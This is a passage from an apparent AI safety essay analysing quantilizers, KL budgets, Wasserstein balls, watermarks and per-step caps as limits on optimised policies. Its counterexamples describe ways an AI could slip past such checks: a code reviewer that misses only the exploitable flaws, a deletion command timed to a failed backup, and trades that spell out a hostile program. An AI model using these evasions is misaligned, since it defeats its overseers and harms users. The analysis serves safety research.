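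A quantilizer multiplies the reference's expected cost by at most 1/q, so a cost that the reference never incurs stays at zero. A Wasserstein ball allows expected cost to rise by up to Lε, even from zero, and gives no guarantee for cost functions steeper than L, but its guarantee still holds when costs can be negative. Carey showed that if hidden rewards are unbounded above and below, only exact imitation has any guarantee. If the hidden reward has slope at most L, however, no policy in the ball can lower its average by more than Lε, even when large benefits and harms cancel out under the reference.

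The bound also holds for heavy-tailed rewards. In the earlier power-law example, a policy raised its average reward by 15 at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If that reward has slope at most 1, the policy's Wasserstein distance from the reference is at least 15.

A Wasserstein ball does not limit expected harm when harm grows faster than distance. Suppose harm equals the square of an output's distance from ordinary outputs. A policy can put probability ε/D on an output at distance D and stay within the ball, but its expected harm is then εD, which grows without limit as D increases. Blanchet and Murthy (2016) prove a general version of this result in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*.

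### Balls around policies and balls around data

Many theorems about Wasserstein balls come from distributionally robust optimisation, which puts the ball around something other than a reference policy. In one of Blanchet and Murthy's applications, an insurer models its reserves with a simple random process, calculates its probability of ruin, and then asks how high that probability could be under any model within a given distance of the simple one. In machine learning, the ball usually surrounds the training data, and developers train a system to perform well on the worst distribution in the ball. Peyré also describes versions for sequential decisions, with balls around the rewards or the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

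A Wasserstein ball around the data represents uncertainty about the world, and the calculation assumes the worst distribution in it. A ball around a policy represents how far designers allow training to move the policy, and optimisation seeks the policy in the ball with the highest proxy reward. Enlarging a ball around the data therefore makes a system more cautious, while enlarging a ball around the policy lets it depart further from the reference. A system trained to be robust to changes in its data may still produce outputs very unlike the reference's.

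The mathematics carries over because both problems look for an extreme value within a ball. Blanchet and Murthy's main theorem, applied to the proxy reward U, gives the highest average that any policy in the ball can reach:

max E_π[U] = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε + E_ρ[ max over y′ of (U(y′) − λ · d(y, y′)) ] }

The best policy draws an output y from the reference and replaces it with the output whose reward, minus λ times its distance from y, is highest. It therefore changes the reference's outputs, whereas a quantilizer only selects among them.

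Suppose the proxy rewards for one, two and four tablets are 0, 1 and 5, and the radius is 0.3. Moving an answer from two tablets to four gains 2 units of reward per tablet, more than any other move. The best policy therefore uses the full radius to move 15% of the probability from two tablets to four, which raises the average reward from 1.3 to 1.9.

### How much probability H can gain

In the running example, the reference produces the harmful output H once in a million draws. Suppose every other output lies at distance D from H. A policy that moves probability p onto H is then at a Wasserstein distance of at least pD from the reference, so a policy in a ball of radius ε can produce H with probability at most one in a million plus ε/D. With a radius of 0.01, the limit is about 1% if D is 1 and about 0.01% if D is 100.

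The rarity of H under the reference hardly affects these limits, which would still be 1% and 0.01% if the reference never produced H. A cap of e, by contrast, limits H to 2.7 in a million. To match that with D = 1, the ball would need a radius of about 1.7 millionths, which would leave very little room for optimisation.

When outputs lie at different distances from H, the worst policy in the ball moves the nearest ones first. Suppose 0.5% of the reference's outputs are at distance 0.5 from H and nearly all the rest are at distance 10. Moving the near outputs uses 0.0025 of the 0.01 budget, and the remaining 0.0075 moves another 0.075% of outputs, so the probability of H can reach about 0.575%. Blanchet and Murthy show that, apart from ties, the highest probability of a harmful set in the ball equals the reference's probability of everything within some distance of that set. Designers therefore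 need to know how often the reference produces outputs close to harmful ones.

### Why the choice of distance matters for text and code

Edit distance counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. The command `rm -rf ./*` deletes the files in the current folder. Removing the full stop turns it into `rm -rf /*`, which tries to delete everything on the computer. Similarly, removing the decimal point turns a dose of "1.0 mg" into "10 mg".

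If the reference usually writes the safe command, a radius of 0.01 allows the policy to write the dangerous one about 1% of the time. A radius of 1, or one edit per output on average, allows the policy to write the dangerous command every time. If the dangerous command causes a loss of one million and the safe one causes none, the loss function has a slope of at least one million, so the guarantee at radius 0.01 allows an expected loss of 10,000.

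Dividing the edit distance by the length of the text makes the problem worse. In a program of 1,000 characters, one edit then counts as 0.001, so a radius of 0.01 allows ten edits in every such program.

Distances based on meaning have other weaknesses. Peyré describes the Word Mover's Distance, which treats a document as a collection of words. Each word is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with related meanings are close together. Replacing a word with a synonym therefore changes the document only by a small distance. But the method ignores word order, so the distance between "give the child paracetamol, not aspirin" and "give the child aspirin, not paracetamol" is zero. A cost function that assigns these two sentences different values has no finite slope under this distance.

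Two extreme choices of distance reproduce constraints from earlier sections. If every pair of different outputs is at distance 1, the Wasserstein distance equals the total variation, as Peyré proves. At the other extreme, *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) sets an infinite distance between data points with different labels, so no finite change can alter a label. If designers likewise put an infinite distance between harmful and harmless outputs, no policy in the ball could produce harmful outputs more often than the reference does. But they would first have to recognise the harmful outputs, and a filter could then block them altogether.

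*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two policies' distributions of a learned harm score instead of measuring distances between texts. This helps only with harms that the score detects.

### Outputs that the reference never produces

If the reference never writes H, a Wasserstein ball still allows the policy to write it with probability ε/D, whereas any finite cap or KL budget rules it out. A Wasserstein ball therefore doesn't protect designers who trust the reference because it never does certain things.

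The same property makes the Wasserstein distance less sensitive than the KL divergence to harmless changes. Suppose the reference always describes a picture with the word "cat" and the optimised policy always uses "kitten". The KL divergence is infinite, just as it would be if the policy always used "table". If the distance between words is based on meaning, the Wasserstein distance is small for "kitten" and large for "table". *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) uses a similar example to argue for a Wasserstein penalty on each next token.

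A standard language model gives every text some probability, so the divergence is large instead of infinite. If the reference gives a paraphrase a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, a policy that always uses that paraphrase has a divergence of 50 nats, although readers might notice no difference. Blanchet and Murthy preferred transport distances for a similar reason. Two models can produce nearly the same samples and still have infinite KL divergence, for example when one is a continuous approximation of a process that moves in steps.

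Neither constraint alone distinguishes harmless novel outputs from dangerous ones. A KL constraint restricts both kinds because they are rare under the reference policy, while a Wasserstein ball allows both if they are close to ordinary outputs. Designers could impose both constraints, but paraphrases would still count toward the KL limit.

### Limiting the largest move

The Wasserstein-1 distance averages over moves, so a policy can leave most outputs alone and move a few of them a long way. Higher orders penalise long moves more heavily. The Wasserstein distance of order p averages d(y, y′)ᵖ and takes the p-th root of the result. Within a ball of radius ε, an output at distance D from all others can gain a probability of at most (ε/D)ᵖ, provided that ε is smaller than D. For a radius of 0.01, this gives:

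| Order | Largest gain for H at distance 1 | Largest gain for H at distance 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Infinity | 0 | 0 |

If the radius is at least D, every order allows the policy to produce H every time. Raising the order therefore does not help against the one-character edit when the radius is one character.

The infinity version limits the largest move in the coupling instead of an average. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) informally describes the ball around a distribution as the set of distributions that can be reached by moving each of its points by at most ε.

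In the tablet example, the coupling in the table moves some answers by three tablets. Another coupling moves 20% of the probability from one tablet to two, and 20% from two tablets to four. Its average distance is also 0.6, but its largest move is two tablets. No coupling has a smaller maximum, so the infinity distance is 2. Within a ball of radius 1 under this distance, the probability of recommending four tablets must stay at exactly 20%, because no other answer is within one tablet of four.

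Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, give an equivalent definition in terms of sets of outputs. For a ball of radius r, it amounts to

π(A) ≤ ρ(Aʳ) for every set A

where Aʳ contains every output within distance r of A. A cap multiplies the reference's probability of A by a constant, whereas this constraint replaces A with a larger set. If the reference never produces anything within r of H, the policy can never produce H. A Wasserstein-1 ball cannot guarantee this at any radius above zero, unless H is infinitely far from ordinary outputs.

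The infinity version comes closest to a per-output limit because every output that the policy can produce must be within r of one that the reference can produce. If the reference is a standard language model, which can in principle produce any text, this requirement excludes no outputs, but the limit on probabilities still applies.

No slope limit is necessary either. Peyré proves that, for a reference with finitely many outputs, the highest expected cost in the ball is the highest cost within distance r of each output, averaged over the reference's outputs. The guarantee is therefore strong when the reference's usual outputs have only safe neighbours. If the reference writes `rm -rf ./*` 30% of the time, a radius of one edit lets the policy write the dangerous `rm -rf /*` 30% of the time. A radius of less than one edit allows no change, because edit distances are whole numbers.

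The definition requires only that a suitable pairing of outputs exists; the policy need not follow it when it runs. Pydi and Jog compare two adversaries attacking a classifier. One sees each data point and moves it by at most r. The other replaces the whole distribution with another in the infinity ball and draws new points that, given the label, are independent of the old ones. Both can cause the same worst-case expected loss, because expected loss depends only on the final distribution. To keep each output within r of what the reference produced on that occasion, a system would have to draw an output from the reference and edit it by no more than r.

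## Counterexamples: equal distributions, different individual outputs

At their strictest, caps, KL budgets and Wasserstein balls require the optimised policy to give every output exactly the same probability as the reference does. Even then, it can still produce any output the reference could. An exact match does ensure that any cost that depends only on the input and the output has the same average under both policies. But a policy that uses information missing from the comparison can match the reference exactly and do far more harm.

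### What an exact match guarantees

Suppose that π(y|x) = ρ(y|x) for every input x and output y, and that both policies receive the same inputs, with P(x) the share of inputs that are x. For any cost c(x, y),

Σ_x P(x) Σ_y π(y|x) c(x, y) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_y ρ(y|x) c(x, y)

because each term on the left equals the corresponding term on the right. The same holds for each input separately. The cost may be unknown, negative or heavy-tailed, as long as its average exists. Only an exact match guarantees this much, as Carey's result on costs with neither a floor nor a ceiling showed.

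The proxy reward also depends on the input and the output, so its average cannot rise either. Requiring an exact match for each input therefore prevents any benefit from optimisation, as measured by the proxy.

Equal distributions do not determine the next output. If the reference policy produces H with probability one in a million, so does the optimised policy, and its first output may be H. Over a million independent outputs, each policy has a 63% chance of producing H at least once.

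*Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) defines the distortion caused by a watermark, a hidden signal in generated content, as a difference between distributions rather than between individual outputs. Comparing individual outputs would mix the watermark's effect with the ordinary randomness of sampling.

### A reviewer that misses only the exploitable flaws

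Suppose a human code reviewer misses 1% of flaws, at random. An automated reviewer also misses 1%, but they are exactly the flaws that an attacker could exploit. In a set of 10,000 flaws, 100 of them exploitable, the results are:

| Type of flaw | Number | Human misses (average) | System misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Other | 9,900 | 99 | 0 |
| All | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |

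Averaged over flaws, each reviewer has a 1% chance of a miss. Their marginal distributions over catches and misses are identical, so every divergence and distance between them is zero. But if a missed exploitable flaw carries a loss of 1,000 and any other miss a loss of 1, the expected total loss is 1,099 for the human and 100,000 for the system.

For a given overall failure rate, a policy can fail on a larger share of dangerous inputs when those inputs are rarer. For example, a policy that produces H once in a million times overall could produce it every time for one user in a million.

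Requiring the system to match the human on each input removes the problem. The human has a 1% chance of missing any given flaw, so the system must also have a 1% chance of missing each flaw, exploitable or not.

This works only if "input" includes everything the policy conditions on. Suppose the system also sees who submitted the code, but the designers compare the reviewers on the code alone. Suppose also that any given piece of code has a 1% chance of coming from one of a few particular authors. The system could miss every flaw from those authors and catch all the others. Its chance of a miss on any given piece of code, averaged over authors, would still be 1%, but an attacker among those authors would get every flaw through.

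It is also hard to check whether the system matches the human on each input. Designers can run the system many times on the same code, but a human who sees the same code twice will remember it, so in practice designers have to compare groups of similar inputs. Grouping flaws by exploitability would reveal the difference, with 100 misses where the human averages one, but grouping them by programming language might not.

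### A small average divergence can hide a large one

KL divergences are never negative, so they cannot cancel out as miss rates do. If the average divergence over inputs is exactly zero, the policies match on every input that occurs. Any budget above zero, however, allows them to differ on individual inputs. The automated reviewer diverges from the human by 4.6 nats on each exploitable flaw and 0.01 nats on each of the others, which averages only 0.056 nats.

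Similarly, a budget of 0.01 nats averaged over prompts allows 10 nats on one prompt in a thousand if the policy copies the reference on the rest. As calculated earlier, 10 nats is enough to raise the probability of H to 76% on those prompts.

Ordinary optimisation can produce this concentration without an attacker. A policy that maximises proxy reward within a budget on average divergence will diverge more on prompts where rewards vary more. Suppose rewards are normally distributed for each prompt, and their standard deviation is 100 times larger on one prompt in a thousand. With an average budget of 0.01 nats, the best policy diverges by about 9.1 nats on the unusual prompts and 0.0009 nats on the others. Rewards may vary more on those prompts because the choice of answer matters more there, or because the proxy is unreliable.

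A limit of 0.01 nats on every prompt would prevent this, but in the same example it would cut the average gain in proxy reward by about two-thirds. Designers could instead keep the averaged budget and monitor individual prompts, but occasional checks are not enough, because a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none of the unusual ones.

### A secret key can determine an output without changing its distribution

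Distortion-free watermarks match the model's distribution exactly for every prompt, even though a secret key determines the text. Providers want watermarks that identify machine-generated text without making it worse. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), future Claude models will watermark their text in a way that readers cannot notice, and several other major providers are also adding watermarks to comply with the EU AI Act.

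Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, start with a simple scheme for a single text, which they treat as a string of bits:

1. The provider draws a list of secret numbers, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and shares it with the detector.
2. For each bit, the model calculates the probability that the bit should be 1, given the prompt and the text so far.
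3. The system writes 1 if the next secret number is no larger than that probability, and 0 otherwise.

For example:

| Bit | Model's probability of 1 | Secret number | Bit written | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.31 | 1 | 1.17 |
| Second | 70% | 0.85 | 0 | 1.90 |
| Third | 20% | 0.12 | 1 | 2.12 |

A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 is at most 0.6 60% of the time. The text 101 therefore has a probability of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 3.6%, to anyone without the key, the same as under the original model. Anyone who has the key, the model and the prompt can predict the text with certainty.

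The detector needs only the text and the key. For each bit, it adds ln(1/u) to the score if the bit is 1 and ln[1/(1 − u)] if it is 0, where u is the secret number for that bit. Text written independently of the key scores 1 per bit on average. Watermarked text scores higher because small secret numbers tend to coincide with 1s and large ones with 0s. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, watermarked text averages 1.69 per bit. Over 100 such bits, unrelated text scores about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, while watermarked text scores about 169.

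Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) extend the idea to whole vocabularies in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*. One version arranges the tokens in random order along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and outputs the token where the secret number falls. With their strongest scheme, they could reliably detect the watermark in 35-token texts from two language models, even after randomly changing 40–50% of the tokens.

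Because the two distributions match exactly, any cost function that does not depend on the key still has the same average under both. Christ and colleagues likewise claim that watermarking preserves quality as long as the definition of quality does not depend on the key.

A watermark key normally has no bearing on harm, but a policy could use other private information the same way. Suppose H is a command that deletes files, which does no damage while the backup system works. The backup fails on one occasion in a million, and the policy can detect the failure, but the designers' records of its inputs omit it. If the policy writes H exactly when the backup has failed, its output distribution matches the reference's on every recorded input, but every H it writes destroys data. The reference writes H equally often but independently of the backup, so its H coincides with a failed backup only once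 in a trillion occasions.

### How much a match can hide

Let w be the information that the policy uses but the comparison leaves out. For a given input x, the average divergence with w taken into account splits into two parts:

average over w of KL(π(·|x, w)‖ρ(·|x)) = KL(π(·|x)‖ρ(·|x)) + I(w; y|x)

The last term is the mutual information between w and the output, which measures how much knowing w reduces uncertainty about the output on average. When the policy matches the reference on x, the other term on the right is zero, so the divergence equals the mutual information. For the automated reviewer, where w indicates whether the flaw is exploitable, the mutual information is 0.056 nats. For a watermarked text of 100 evenly balanced bits, it is 69 nats.

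Under an exact match, the hidden part cannot exceed the entropy of the reference's output, which is the average of −ln ρ(y|x). A nearly deterministic reference therefore leaves little room for a signal. Similarly, Kuditipudi and colleagues prove that if a model's text is almost entirely predictable, no detector can reliably tell watermarked text from ordinary text, even with the key. However, a policy may need very little information to cause harm. In the backup example, it needs only about 15 millionths of a nat per output to put every H on the worst occasion.

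Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMark*, require closeness for each key instead of on average over keys. They prove that an exact match for each key makes the output independent of the key, so the text can carry no message, and they therefore allow a small divergence. In their example with two equally likely tokens, a total variation of 0.1 lets each token carry 0.029 bits. A thousand such tokens could in principle carry 29 bits, enough to identify one user among 500 million. With a limit of 0.01, a thousand tokens could carry only about 0.3 bits, because for small limits the information shrinks with the square of the limit.

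Designers do not need a match for every possible w. Computers normally sample with a pseudorandom generator, whose seed (starting number) also determines the output. This is harmless if the seed is unrelated to anything that affects the cost, which designers can arrange by drawing the random numbers themselves from a source that the policy can neither predict nor influence.

### Matching for one text and for many

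The simple scheme preserves the distribution of a single text no longer than the key. If the provider reuses the key, two answers to the same yes-or-no question always agree, so a user who asks for a different answer may not get one. If yes and no each have a 50% probability, independent answers would agree only half the time. *CertMark* (2026) states its guarantee for a single generation and notes that repeating a prompt with the same key reproduces the same text.

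In *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between watermarks that preserve the distribution of one token, one text and many texts. They prove that no watermark can preserve the distribution of many texts if keys repeat.

Let p be the model's probability of some text, and p_k its probability when the key is k. For the distribution of single texts to match the model's, p_k must average p over the keys. For the distribution of pairs that share a key to match too, the average of p_k² must equal p². The variance of p_k is then zero, so p_k equals p for every key and the key has no effect.

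Using a new key for every text is impractical because the detector has to try them all. If each key wrongly flags one unrelated text in 10,000, then 10,000 keys together flag about 63% of unrelated texts.

Kuditipudi and colleagues instead use one long list of secret numbers and start each text at a random point in it. Texts then rarely share any numbers if the list is much longer than m × T², where m is the length of each text and T is the number of texts. For 100 texts of 1,000 tokens, the list would need far more than 10 million numbers, and detection takes longer as the list grows.

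In their full scheme, Christ and colleagues generate the opening of each text with real randomness until it is unpredictable enough to be almost certainly unique. A keyed pseudorandom function then turns the opening into the secret numbers used to generate the rest. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even if it sends many prompts and chooses them based on earlier answers. An observer with unlimited computing power might still detect a difference.

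Practical schemes have often failed to meet this standard. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) developed statistical tests for three prominent families of watermark and found that most of the popular practical schemes can be detected from the model's answers alone.

The variance argument also suggests testing for private information by repeating an input while the hidden circumstances stay the same. If human misses are random, two independent reviewers both miss a given flaw once in 10,000 times. Two runs of the automated reviewer both miss 1% of flaws. The test cannot be run if the hidden circumstances change between runs. Even a match for every input and every w does not rule out harm that several outputs cause together.

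### Betting on where an output came from

A comment under Taylor's post on quantilizers suggests training the policy against an adversary that bets, at some odds, that an output came from the AI rather than the reference. This game needs no cost function, whereas checking Taylor's cost limit directly would require searching over all possible cost functions.

To see what such an adversary can detect, suppose that a fair coin decides which policy produces each output. The adversary sees the output and may bet on the AI, winning 1 if it is right and losing r if it is wrong. Its expected gain from betting whenever it sees y is

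½ · [π(y) − r · ρ(y)]

This is positive only if y's probability ratio exceeds r. At r = 1/q, an ideal adversary can therefore profit exactly when the policy breaks the quantilizer's cap. At even odds (r = 1), it can profit unless the policies are identical. Its best expected gain is then half the total variation between them, which Kim and colleagues describe as the greatest advantage any distinguisher can have.

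A real adversary must learn which outputs to bet on. Suppose the cap is 10 and the policy raises H from one in a million to one in 10,000. Betting on H at r = 10 is profitable, but the AI produces H only about once in 20,000 rounds. If H were a thousand times rarer under both policies, the AI would produce it only about once in 20 million rounds. Training against such an adversary may therefore fail to enforce the cap on the rare outputs it is supposed to control.

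The result also depends on what the adversary sees. If it sees only whether a reviewer missed a flaw, it gains no advantage from the automated reviewer. If it also sees the code and can recognise exploitable flaws, each exploitable miss is 100 times more likely to come from the automated reviewer than from the human. An adversary with the watermark key can nearly always identify the source of watermarked text, but Christ and colleagues proved that no efficient adversary without the key has a noticeable advantage. Passing the test therefore does not show that a policy does not use private information.

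A failed test is more informative, since a steady profit proves that the policies differ. But the bets are about which policy produced an output, not whether the output is harmful. If the reference produces H and the policy matches it, the adversary has no reason to bet when H appears.

### Rules that limit a single output

If the reference policy can produce H, a rule that forbids H prevents the optimised policy from matching the reference distribution exactly. Designers therefore have to choose between an exact match and forbidding some of the reference's outputs.

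Designers can restrict a policy's support, the set of outputs to which it gives any probability, by removing outputs to which the reference policy gives low probability. The watermark of Kim and colleagues does this token by token, keeping a fixed number of the most likely next tokens (53 in their cost comparison). This rule excludes harmful texts that require an unusual token, but it also excludes harmless texts with unusual wording and still allows harmful texts made of common tokens.

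A threshold on the probability of whole texts is no better. A threshold of one in 100,000 would exclude H in the running example, but also almost every text of ordinary length. For example, a text of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰.

Filtering outputs requires recognising H and also takes computation, since a filter that passes a fraction a of outputs needs 1/a draws on average. An early scheme by Christ and colleagues is effectively a filter. It assigns each text a string of b random-looking bits and redraws until all of them are 0, which takes 2^b draws on average, or 1,024 for b = 10. Every text the scheme watermarks satisfies this rule, yet the distribution looks unchanged to anyone without the key, so a strict rule on individual outputs need not be visible in the distribution.

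Redrawing also multiplies the probability of every output that passes the filter by 1/a, where a is the probability that a single draw passes. If a filter rejects 90% of outputs but lets H through, H becomes ten times as likely, just as it can under a 0.1-quantilizer. A system that gives no answer after a rejection avoids this increase, but it leaves 90% of requests unanswered.

After drawing y, the system can calculate π(y|x)/ρ(y|x) and withhold y if the ratio is above k. In the earlier example with a KL budget of 1 nat, the policy produced H 9.5% of the time, at a ratio of about 95,000. A check with k = 10 would withhold H every time and let the other outputs through. If the system then replaced each withheld output with a draw from the reference, H would appear about once in 10 million outputs.

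The check requires both models' probabilities for each output, and it can discard most of what optimisation gained. A 0.01-quantilizer that takes the whole top 1% makes each of its outputs 100 times as likely as the reference does, so a limit of 50 on this ratio would reject them all. A less strict rule accepts every output whose ratio is at most k, and accepts any other output with probability k divided by its ratio. With k = 50, this rejects only half of the quantilizer's outputs. If the system gives no answer after a rejection, the probability of delivering any particular output is still at most k times its probability under the reference.

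Long texts make k hard to choose. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.1, the whole text has a ratio of almost 14,000. A limit on whole texts may therefore reject harmless changes in style, while a limit on each token allows a large ratio for the whole text.

The ratio must also account for any private information that could affect the harm. In the backup example, H's ratio is 1 when averaged over the state of the backup, but one million when the backup has failed.

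## Dependence between outputs: counterexamples and ways to specify it

A policy can satisfy a strict limit on each output and still cause far more harm than you would expect from the limit, because some harms come from combinations of outputs. Taylor illustrated this with two games in the 2015 post that contains her theorem about single decisions.

In each game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The reference policy picks both numbers uniformly at random. A 12.5% quantilizer that treats the games separately draws each number from the top eighth of the range, 0.875 to 1. If it instead treats the games as a single decision, it draws from the top eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

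Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. The reference policy produces such a pair once in 64 attempts. Separate quantilization produces one every time, so it multiplies the expected cost by 64. Joint quantilization produces such a pair 12.5% of the time, so it multiplies the expected cost by 8, the limit designers would expect at q = 12.5%.

Quantilizing each game separately exceeds that limit because each game contributes its own factor of 8. With ten games, and a harm that occurs only when all ten numbers are above 0.875, the expected harm would rise by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion.

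The joint quantilizer stays within the limit by making the second number depend on the first. After a first number of 0.6, the second must be at least 0.9, but after 0.95 it can be as low as 0.55. Joint quantilization earns an average of 1.67 over the two games, compared with 1.88 for separate quantilization and 1 for the reference. The gap between joint and separate quantilization widens with the number of decisions. Over a million games, joint quantilization adds only about 475 to the reference's average of 500,000, while separate quantilization adds 437,500.

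### A harmful program written in stock trades

Separate quantilization is safe if the total cost is the sum of a cost for each game. The expected total cost then depends only on each output's marginal distribution, not on how the outputs depend on each other. If each game's expected cost rises at most eightfold, so does the expected total. Taylor calls the resulting requirement the additive cost constraint and warns that relying on it may be dangerous.

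Her example is an AI that buys or sells one share of Google every minute, with a coin toss as the reference policy. Another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. The AI chooses its trades so that the record is the source code of a hostile AI.

The reference policy, a fair coin, gives both options in each trade a probability of 50%, so the AI can make no trade more than twice as likely. If the total cost were the sum of the costs of individual trades, the AI's expected cost would be at most twice the coin's. But the coin would write the program, which takes a million trades, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, while the AI writes it with certainty.

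Each trade stays within its limit, but the assumption that the total cost equals the sum of the trades' costs is false. Designers cannot confirm that assumption by inspecting the policy, because it depends on something outside the policy, in this case what another computer does with the record.

Even if the probabilities for each trade had to match the reference policy's exactly, the AI could still get the hostile program to run half the time. It could toss one coin at the start, then write the program after heads and the program with every bit flipped after tails. Each trade would then be a purchase or a sale with a probability of exactly 50%, as under the reference policy.

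Taylor notes that independent quantilization would not lead to this outcome. Ranking each trade by its own expected profit does not favour trades that spell out a program. However, this depends on where the rankings come from. At q = 50%, the quantilizer always makes the more profitable trade, so anyone who could control the share price from minute to minute could determine the record of trades.

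### Separating dependence from changes in single outputs

Total correlation measures how strongly outputs depend on each other. It is the KL divergence of their joint distribution from the product of their marginals, and it is zero exactly when the outputs are independent. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the average information saved by encoding a sequence as a whole instead of each part separately.

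Suppose that the reference draws n outputs independently from ρ. Write π(y₁,…,yₙ) for the optimised policy's joint distribution and πᵢ for the marginal distribution of output i. Multiplying and dividing by the marginals splits the log ratio in two:

ln [ π(y₁,…,yₙ) / Πᵢ ρ(yᵢ) ] = ln [ π(y₁,…,yₙ) / Πᵢ πᵢ(yᵢ) ] + Σᵢ ln [ πᵢ(yᵢ) / ρ(yᵢ) ]

Averaging both sides over the optimised policy's outputs gives

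joint KL divergence = total correlation + Σᵢ KL(πᵢ‖ρ)

Cook (2025) proves this identity in *A Hierarchical Decomposition of Kullback-Leibler Divergence* and checks it numerically on draws without replacement. Each draw taken alone has the reference distribution, so the whole divergence is total correlation. *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) earlier used the same split for the internal variables of neural networks that learn compressed descriptions of data.

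For example, twenty copies of a trading system might each buy or sell with a probability of 50% under the reference, independently of one another. Under the optimised policy, all twenty buy with a probability of 50%, and otherwise all twenty sell. Every copy's marginal distribution matches the reference, so the sum on the right is zero. Twenty independent trades would have 20 bits of entropy, but these have only 1, so the total correlation is 19 bits. The probability that all twenty sell rises from about one in a million to one half.

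Much weaker dependence can also matter. If every marginal still matches and the total correlation is only 0.1 nats, the probability that all twenty sell can reach about 1.2%, more than 12,000 times its value under the reference.

Checking the copies in pairs may not reveal that they are dependent. Suppose two copies each sell with probability 1/2, independently of each other, and a third sells exactly when the other two disagree. Any two of the three decisions are independent but together determine the third, so the total correlation is 1 bit. Cook divides total correlation into contributions from pairs, triples and larger groups, and here the whole bit comes from the triple.

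Taylor's trading AI shows that a policy can coordinate its outputs perfectly without any statistical dependence between them. If the AI writes the program with certainty, the total correlation is zero, because each trade is fixed in advance and learning one reveals nothing new about the others. By the identity, its divergence of a million bits then comes entirely from the individual trades, at 1 bit each. In the version with a coin toss at the start, the individual trades contribute nothing and the total correlation is 999,999 bits.

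### Caps on whole sequences and on single steps

The strictest way to control combinations of outputs is to cap the joint distribution:

π(y₁,…,yₙ) ≤ k · ρ(y₁,…,yₙ) for every sequence

Taylor's theorem then applies to the sequence as if it were one output, and its limit on expected cost covers costs that depend on all n outputs at once. Designers can enforce the cap with best-of-k sampling on complete sequences.

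This guarantee sharply limits the total gain in reward because all the decisions share one factor of k. When the rewards of separate decisions are independent and similar in size, the total gain grows only with the square root of their number, as in the million games above. The cap also has to cover everything that could interact. If many copies of a system run at the same time, each would have to track how much of the factor the others have used.

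Designers can instead cap every step, given all the steps before it:

π(yₜ | y₁,…,yₜ₋₁) ≤ α · ρ(yₜ | y₁,…,yₜ₋₁)

The per-step ratios multiply, so after T steps a sequence can be up to αᵀ times as likely as under the reference. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) proves the corresponding guarantee for an agent in an unknown environment. If the reference policy breaks a safety rule in at most a fraction ε of episodes, a policy with the cap α breaks it in at most a fraction ε · αᵀ. The environment's probabilities appear in both policies' products and cancel, so the bound can be applied without knowing them.

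Even a small cap compounds quickly. In a simulated navigation task with ε = 0.9% and at most 21 steps, the limit reached 100%, making it useless, when α was about 1.25. Over the same range of α, Cloete and colleagues calculated an upper bound from 1,000 test episodes that stayed near 2.5%. They describe their guarantee as very conservative for long episodes. A policy reaches αᵀ only if it raises the probability of the dangerous action by the full factor at every step leading to an accident, which is unlikely when it is optimised for some other goal. But an agent with a reason to head for the accident could do it, and designers who want to exclude that case need an α very close to 1. For example, keeping αᵀ at 10 over 1,000 steps requires an α of 1.0023.

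A cap on each step restricts dependence, unlike a cap on marginals. If the twenty copies trade in turn and can see the earlier trades, the first copy has a ratio of 1 and each of the others a ratio of 2. A step cap of 1.1 therefore rules out their behaviour, even though all twenty marginals match the reference.

### A KL budget for the whole lifetime

A lifetime KL budget limits the divergence of the complete sequence. The chain rule shows how single steps use it up. Because the probability of a sequence is a product, its log ratio is a sum over steps, and averaging gives

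KL(π‖ρ) = Σₜ E_π [ KL( π(·|y₁,…,yₜ₋₁) ‖ ρ(·|y₁,…,yₜ₋₁) ) ]

*Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures* (2018) lists the chain rule as a basic property of KL divergence and uses the divergence to derive formulas for total correlation. When the twenty copies trade in turn, the first uses none of the budget and each of the other nineteen uses 1 bit, again totalling 19 bits.

The chain rule holds even if the reference's outputs depend on each other, and it also works for agents that receive observations between actions. Cohen and colleagues define their budget by the worst case over everything the agent might observe, so that the limit holds whatever the environment does.

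A lifetime budget also limits events that involve many outputs and, as with single outputs, the limit is tighter for events that are less probable under the reference. With a budget of 10 nats, the trading AI could write any particular million-bit program with a probability of at most about 1.5 in 100,000, because the coin's log-probability of writing it is about −693,000 nats. With the same budget, the probability that all twenty copies sell could be as high as 76%. A lifetime budget is therefore much better at preventing long, intricate coordination than at preventing short harmful patterns.

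Like the joint cap, the budget leaves little for each decision. A budget of 10 nats spread evenly over a million decisions allows 0.00001 nats for each. If rewards are normally distributed, this raises the average reward per decision by 0.0045 standard deviations.

### Costs that add up over steps

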